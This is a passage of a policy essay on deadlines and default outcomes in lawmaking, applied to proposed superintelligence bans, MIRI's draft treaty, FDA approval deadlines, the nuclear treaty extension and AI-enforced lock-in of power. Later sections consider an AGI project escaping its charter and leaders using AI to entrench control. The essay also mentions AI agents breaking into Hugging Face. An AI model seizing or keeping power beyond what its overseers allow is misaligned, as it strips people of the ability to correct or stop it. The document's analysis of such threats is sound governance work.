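South Africa and Colorado made decisions on the substance. In both, the people who could have blocked a new law disliked the default even more than the law. In South Africa they also had no way to postpone the default, and Colorado's legislators had already postponed it once by the time of the lawsuit. These are only eight cases, and I chose them because they differ, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

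The size of the threat seems to matter less than whether someone has to carry it out. Dissolving Parliament is a far heavier penalty than adding two words to a marriage vow, but only the new wording would have taken effect automatically. The sequester did take effect automatically, but it failed because enough members preferred it to the compromise on offer.

Suppose a legislature cannot agree on safety standards for powerful AI models and gives itself two years to write them. If the default after two years is no standards, the companies can wait. If the default is a ban on releasing new models, the companies will bargain, but opponents of AI may prefer to wait, and the legislature will come under heavy pressure to move the date. A better default might be a workable standard that satisfies neither side fully, such as an existing international one that an independent body can apply without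 further action by the legislature. Both sides would then have something to gain by writing a better one.

### A ban on superintelligence until when?

Defaults matter even more in proposals to ban superintelligence, because most supporters do not want a ban to last forever and so have to say what would end it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably" and the idea has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have since signed it. The organisers do not object to AI in general, and wrote in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help people flourish.

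By default, the ban continues until both conditions hold. The signatories set no date for reviewing the conditions, didn't say who would judge whether they had been met, and didn't require any body to check. The first condition, scientific consensus, is easier to assess, since an expert panel could report whether researchers agree without recommending what to do about it. The second, strong public support, could be measured by an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and these might give different answers. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Nobody has said whether 64% in favour of lifting the ban would count as strong support.

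Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to the exit condition, "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research could continue in practice under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He also thought that enforcing the rule would take a global body with far too much power.

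Ball's critics replied that a statement of principle can come before a plan. Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, argued that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. thezvi, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk. One reader of his post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions.

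The child labour comparison answers the complaint about vagueness, but not Ball's point about research. If the only convincing evidence of safety comes from experiments that the ban forbids, the first condition can never be met, and a temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone choosing that. The same can happen even when scientists deliver their evidence, as they did on whaling, where the votes still fell short.

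### Who could lift the halt in MIRI's draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible legal text for such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 computing operations, keeps large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and restricts research that would make AI more capable.

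The agreement has no end date. The coalition would hold a review conference every three years, but only an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend the main text, and both must agree. Scher and colleagues suggest the halt might end once safety researchers have a years-long record of solving such problems, experts agree that the methods work, misuse controls are strong, and a single, globally monitored project can proceed with caution. They leave the details open to debate, and MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles lists no test for lifting the halt.

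Either government could therefore keep the halt in place on its own, which makes lifting it by mistake less likely. Suppose that at each conference a government has a 50% chance of correctly judging superintelligence safe when it is safe, and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe when it isn't. If one government decided alone, the chance of wrongly lifting the halt within ten conferences, or 30 years, would be about 65%. If both had to agree and judged independently, it would be about 10%. The chance of lifting the halt when superintelligence is safe would still be about 94% over the same period.

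The assumption that each vote is independent of the last is weak. The same countries voted the same way on whaling for decades, and a government that gains from the halt, perhaps because it was behind when the halt began, could refuse to end it every time. The other government would then have to accept the halt or leave the agreement. Leaving requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Japan could leave the whaling body with far milder consequences.

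Countries outside the Council would have no vote on lifting the halt, although they would have given up the same chips. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let any member, however small, keep the ban in force. An amendment needed either every member's acceptance or a recommendation from a 15-member council that no member rejected within 90 days. The newer draft makes the halt much easier to lift but leaves that decision to the two countries most likely to race each other.

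### Smaller defaults inside the draft

The two versions also differ on what happens when officials don't reply. Under the earlier draft, a country that wants to train a medium-sized model, using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, reports its plans to a new agency. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the country can go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline without limit. Under the newer version, according to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve such a run, so it presumably can't go ahead if either side fails to reply. The change prevents runs from going ahead just because an overloaded agency didn't respond, but it lets either country hold up the other's harmless projects.

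Under the emergency rule in both drafts, by contrast, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A majority of the 15 members could approve it in the earlier draft, but in the newer one either Washington or Beijing could bring back the looser limit during the emergency by refusing. Alternatively, a tighter limit could stand until both governments voted to remove it or a fixed term of perhaps a year ran out, in case the official had overreacted.

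An unchanged limit would also become less strict over time, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, and why the technical body can lower the limits between conferences unless a council member vetoes the change.

### Does the ban have an exit plan?

Some people who share MIRI's worries object that its draft has no exit plan. They doubt that rival governments can keep such an agreement for 30 years. If it broke down, they argue, the race would resume, and the ban on research would have slowed the safety work that the halt was supposed to make time for. These critics would rather developers build the most capable systems that people can still control, and use those systems for safety research.

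*AI 2040*, a rival plan from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The date is part of a scenario, not a legal deadline, and the governments would still have to decide in 2039 whether the world was ready and what to do if it wasn't.

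Defenders of the halt reply that the draft does provide a way to end it. The draft's last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely, and the Council could approve new development once researchers made a credible case. Defenders argue that detailed tests written now would be guesswork, and that people with better information should write them later. This fairly answers the charge that no procedure exists, but the procedure depends on a later decision-maker who wants to use it, and a government content with the halt would not.

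Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a more specific way out of a halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they argue that it can't, because researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or some group would get round the ban. They would use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, until human researchers were good enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. If this meant genetic changes before birth, the new researchers would need at least 20 years to grow up and train. In that case, the halt would have to last about as long as the critics think is impossible.

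Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an open-ended halt because leaders could shorten it later, whereas a short one might prove too short. If the halt has no end date, a single government can keep it going by refusing to agree to lift it, as the opponents of whaling have done. A halt that expires after five years unless both governments renew it can be ended by a single refusal, much as New START ended. The open-ended halt looks safer because it can be lifted later and a superintelligence may be impossible to undo, as long as a government that wants to leave does not simply walk out.

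Two additions would make the open-ended version less likely to stay in force out of habit. First, the coalition could set aside a fixed share of the monitored chips for safety experiments, so that Ball's objection did not come true by accident. The earlier draft already let two-thirds of the council approve exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the computing limit, and the newer one also allows some specialised runs. Second, an independent panel could report on every condition for lifting the halt before each conference, and both governments would then have to vote. Either could still refuse to lift it, but it would have to publish what evidence would change its mind, so the other could judge whether the next conference was worth waiting for.

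## Will whoever decides later be better placed?

Defenders of MIRI's open-ended halt expect people with better information to write the tests for ending it. Later decision-makers may well know more, but only if someone has collected evidence in the meantime. They may also be rushed, or have an interest in keeping powers that their predecessors meant to be temporary. Drafters can prepare for these problems when they postpone the decision.

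### Collecting evidence before making rules

Time alone doesn't raise later accuracy, as the European Commission found when it reviewed its AI lists before anyone had enforced the rules.

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would hold off on strict rules for advanced AI while building up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate it well. Their argument assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that some government oversight is inevitable for a technology with major military uses, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

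Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, as long as it doesn't slow innovation. A measure that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of helping breaks even if the help would be worth $20 billion, which is tiny compared with the industrial revolution. The argument is weaker for costs other than money, and they accept that governments should be wary of measures that could backfire.

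Reporting duties are among the least burdensome ways to inform later decisions. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, though some conservatives objected to basing the rule on a defence production law. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

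Confidential reports like these can contain trade secrets, while public statements let academics and campaigners check a company's claims. Winter and Bullock want both, followed by independent audits, and they also want better protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 adds protection only for employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, and in much of the world employees who report a danger that breaks no law have little protection. Winter and Bullock's example of such a danger is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. A company could probably have released such a model without warning and without breaking the law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report specific dangers of this kind to a federal agency.

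Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock want to give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a basis in law and more money, since its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. They also want security standards for AI companies, because once a foreign power has stolen a model, a government can no longer decide who uses it.

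Forethought suggests that an international project could improve later decisions by restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all automated AI research, and encouraging AI that helps with forecasting and ethical deliberation. It is uncertain whether developers can separate these abilities, since a system that reasons well about policy may also reason well about how to build better AI.

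### What preparation leaves unsettled

Officials who gain new powers may look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) accepts that some readers will object to his proposals on these grounds, and he can't rule out abuse. He replies that his main proposals give governments information rather than the power to forbid anything, and that elected bodies can supervise the agencies.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of political abuse. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against the company because of its position in contract talks. But officials might need those same powers in a real emergency. Other critics think private bodies could regulate AI well enough. Winter and Bullock reply that the leading proposals for private regulation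 still need a capable public office to license the regulators and remove the bad ones.

Some people want strict rules now because they worry that a technology could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to correct it. Winter and Bullock reply that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to undo rules once they have made them. They also rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This rule of thumb is least reliable for the kind of technology their critics worry about.

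The essay also sets no date or threshold for moving from preparation to rules. It appeared in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who accept all its assumptions could disagree about whether the time for rules has now come. One reader of Bullock's summary commented that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Radical optionality should make a later decision more accurate but does little to make one more likely, so a government that adopts it still needs a date or a trigger.

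A new administration can also dismantle what the last one built, as happened with the reporting rule. Another reader pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and much of the technology industry. The reader doubted that such an agency could keep expert staff. If Congress wrote the reporting duty and the testing body into law, they would be harder for a later president to remove, though that president could still appoint people who ignored the evidence.

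### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Evidence is of little use to an official who has no time to consider it. The best-studied example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Patients and drug companies complained for years that it was too slow. Under a 1992 law, the industry began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to decide on most applications within set times. These are now six months for "priority" drugs and ten months for most others, reduced from twelve in 1997.

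The deadlines shortened average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But in March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggesting that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were much more likely to develop serious safety problems later. The study used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

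The FDA found errors in the data. In July Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. He said the agency had missed many too, and he published his raw data with a 151-page memo. His revised figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, showed a smaller gap but did not change his conclusion. The FDA published its own count for the same number of drugs.

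| Count | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 study, warnings or withdrawals | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 revision, warnings or withdrawals | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| FDA, withdrawals for safety | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) |
| FDA, new black-box warnings | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) |

In the agency's count, drugs approved near a deadline still did worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If deadlines had no effect, a gap at least as large would turn up about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% of the time for warnings. The numbers are also very small, since five of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline left the market, compared with the two or three expected at the rate for other drugs.

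The two sides disagreed mostly about the drugs approved at other times. At Carpenter's revised rate of 5%, about 11 of those 226 drugs had a problem of either kind, but the FDA counted 19 with new warnings alone.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of the agency's decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approvals were unusually rare in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress shortened the limit, and the new deadline is the only obvious explanation.

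They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suggest that reviewers gave too little time to the final stages, such as settling the label and the plans for managing risks. The agency had reason to hurry, because it could quickly and publicly lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets, while a bad approval might not be discovered for years.

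Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data still contained errors and the models left out obvious explanations. After making corrections, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had answered the original study, so both sides had already taken a position. A plausible rival explanation is that difficult applications take longer, so the drugs that reach the deadline may be riskier to begin with.

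Evidence from other countries makes the effect of haste more believable. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. About 18.6% came in December, more than double the 8.3% that an even spread would produce, and approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They found that drugs approved in these rushes were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. How hard a drug is to assess has little to do with the calendar, so this comparison is less open to the objection about hard cases. But companies choose when to apply, which could explain some of the pattern.

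Regulators rushed to finish by December even though no law or quota required it, so an official deadline may not need a heavy penalty to make people hurry. If a legislature gives an AI regulator 60 days to judge each new model and cuts the regulator's budget when it is late, the regulator will probably meet the deadline, but some of its judgements will be worse.

The study by Carpenter and colleagues does not show that deadlines do more harm than good. It covered only drugs that the FDA approved, so it could not count patients who would have died waiting for a slower decision. In the earlier illustration, suppose that a deadline raises the chance of a return from 50% to 90% but reduces later accuracy from 80% to 70%. Deferring is then worth 56 instead of 45, which is still less than the 60 for deciding at once.

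Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank", where reviewers would look at them again before final permission. The second idea suits AI well. A regulator that met its deadline could allow release to a few customers, and a different team could then review the decision before general release. This review has to come before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall published weights as a regulator can recall a drug. It would also help if a regulator that missed its deadline only had to publish its reasons and a new date.

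### What the nuclear powers promised in 1995

A later decision-maker with good evidence and enough time may still be worse placed if the balance of power has shifted. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the start of 1967 could join without giving them up, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to renounce the weapons for ever in return for a promise to negotiate.

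As a compromise, the members agreed to hold a conference after 25 years, where a majority of them would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Countries without nuclear weapons could use that choice to demand progress on disarmament.

When the conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in New York in April 1995, the nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. More than a hundred of the 178 members eventually sponsored a Canadian proposal for one, enough to pass it without the other members' support. But a divided vote would have made the treaty look weak, which gave those other members bargaining power. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that supporters described as "permanence with accountability".

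In the package, members promised to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and to start talks at once on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. The nuclear powers promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, and "utmost restraint" on testing until the ban took effect. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which mattered a great deal to the Arab states. Members also strengthened the review conferences they held every five years.

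China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension. In June France announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out six tests by the following January. Countries without nuclear weapons protested, but they could no longer withhold the extension.

The members finished the test ban treaty in September 1996, within the year they had named, though it is still not in force. They made less progress on the promises that had no date. Talks on nuclear material have still not begun, more than 30 years later, and there is no nuclear-free zone in the Middle East. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed text on substance, in 2015 because of a dispute over that zone. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than half since 1995, but mostly because the United States and Russia retired Cold War weapons, partly under agreements of their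 own.

Members can still leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Threatening to leave would give most countries little leverage, because their neighbours might then seek nuclear weapons too. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Even so, the treaty's old end date may have put little pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. The world's arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s, when those powers already knew that the 1995 conference was coming. There was also a good argument for making the treaty permanent, because a country that expects it to expire in 25 years has a reason to keep the option of building a bomb.

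Indonesia and ten other members had proposed a compromise in which the treaty would continue for successive periods of 25 years, each starting automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. The treaty would have been unlikely to lapse by accident, and members could have bargained again in 2020. Alternatively, they could have made the extension permanent only when the test ban took effect. Instead, they gave up a recurring decision in exchange for promises that they had no comparable means of enforcing.

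### When AI enforces the rules

After 1995 the treaty still depended on governments to keep it, and any of them could change its mind. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove that dependence. MacAskill set out their reasoning for Forethought, starting from a world in which one country, company or alliance is far stronger than the rest and wants to make a constitution permanent.

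The country would train an AGI to understand its constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI enough power to do this, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police robot obey the constitution. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroyed one. The systems in use would change as they learned, so the original copy would check from time to time that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

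Two countries could use the same method for a treaty. They would have to verify that all the military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty, which would require understanding how AI systems work inside much better than anyone does now. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they could avoid war or economic conflict.

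A sceptic can point out that no constitution or empire has lasted indefinitely, so a future one probably wouldn't either. MacAskill replies that people have lost control of the future for reasons that technology could remove. Rulers die, and they can't fully choose their successors' values. Inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. A ruler who lived indefinitely, with obedient robots and no rivals, would face few of these problems.

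The scheme still depends on several uncertain steps. Developers would have to give an AGI a precise goal and be sure that it had that goal, which they can't do reliably today. The constitution would have to cover situations that its writers never imagined, or the AGI would in effect write new rules whenever it interpreted the old ones. One army hidden from both inspectors and the AGI could be enough to break a treaty.

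A government would not need to solve all this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure power for ten years, use them to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. If they have an 80% chance of surviving the first term, and the chance of failure then halves each term, to 10%, 5% and so on, the chance that they never lose power is about 65%. If the chance of surviving each term stayed at 80%, they would have only about an 11% chance of lasting ten terms. Temporary power can become permanent in this example because the leaders use each term to make losing power in the next one less likely.

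Leaders might have respectable reasons to hold on to power. MacAskill expects very rapid AI progress to bring dangers such as widely available biological weapons, and expects surveillance to help control them. The same surveillance would help leaders stay in office. They could even think it reckless to hand power to a possible successor with worse values.

The same technology could make an end date much harder to ignore. Kenya's president could decline to dissolve Parliament in 2020 because the constitution relied on him to do it. But if a law gave a government emergency powers until 1 January 2035, and every military and police system refused orders under those powers from that day, the government could not carry on simply by ignoring the date. Winter and Bullock make a similar recommendation, that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders and that the law should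 bar officials from using systems that fail tests of this.

AI could enforce an expiry date or help a government escape it, depending on who can retrain the systems. A government that controls the training could delete the date, give the systems a false one, or have a compliant legislature extend its powers so that its orders remained legal. Several independent bodies would therefore have to be able to inspect the systems and approve any change to them. These bodies would also need the power to correct a mistake in the rule, which they too could misuse. A partial answer is to have AI enforce only procedures, such as term limits and the need for a vote, and leave the content of the laws to people.

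### Can an end date bind the strongest power?

An international AGI project would make this problem urgent. Forethought argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. It would then be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project under explicitly interim rules. Countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances that they would keep their independence.

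The case for interim rules is good. Governments would probably write the project's charter in a hurry, to organise a research programme, and few of them would agree to let it govern the world. Calling the rules interim also makes it easier for smaller countries to join, as it did for Intelsat's members. But, as with Forethought's draft treaty, the project might no longer need these countries' agreement by the time they renegotiated.

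End dates have sometimes held against a dominant ruler, but the one in Germany's Enabling Act failed. The German parliament passed the act in March 1933, letting Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. By the time it was due to expire in 1937, the only legal party was his own. Parliament renewed it that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The end date never constrained him because he had used the first four years to remove everyone who could have blocked a renewal.

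In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote a constitution in 1980 that gave him eight years as president from March 1981. Voters would then accept or reject the military's candidate for another eight-year term. Pinochet was the candidate in October 1988 and lost by about 56% to 44%. By several accounts, he asked the heads of the navy, air force and police for emergency powers that night, and they refused. He gave up the presidency in March 1990 but remained head of the army until 1998.

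Pinochet was the most powerful man in Chile, but he could not act without other commanders, who had their own forces and their own reasons to respect the vote. An AGI project might have no one like those commanders. If its systems could do the work of soldiers, police and engineers, its leaders would need far less cooperation than any past ruler did.

How late the end date can be depends on how long others can resist the project. Suppose keeping power after the date is worth 100 to the project's leaders and handing it over is worth 40. If they refuse, other governments may be able to impose a loss of 80 on them. The leaders will hand over power only if they think the chance of that loss is above 75%. Say the chance is 95% when the project starts and falls by ten points a year as the project grows stronger. After two years it has dropped to 75%, so an end date in the fifth year comes about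 three years too late. These numbers are invented, but if the project's power grows quickly, a later date can be worth much less than an early one, even if the charter's wording is otherwise the same.

Separate custody could slow that decline. Forethought's plan for the founders to share control of the computing power and the models would put several governments in the position of Chile's commanders. These controls are most useful if they are set up before the project has anything dangerous to protect. The founders would also need to be sure that no one had an unlocked copy of the models, because anyone with one could ignore the controls.

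The founders shouldn't wait for the final date to find out whether the project will obey its charter. The charter could make smaller powers, such as the exclusive right to train the largest models, expire every year unless the founders vote to renew each one. They could deliberately let that right lapse in the first year. If the project stopped the training as required, they would have some reason to trust it to comply on the later dates. If it carried on, they would find out while they could still cut off its chips and electricity.
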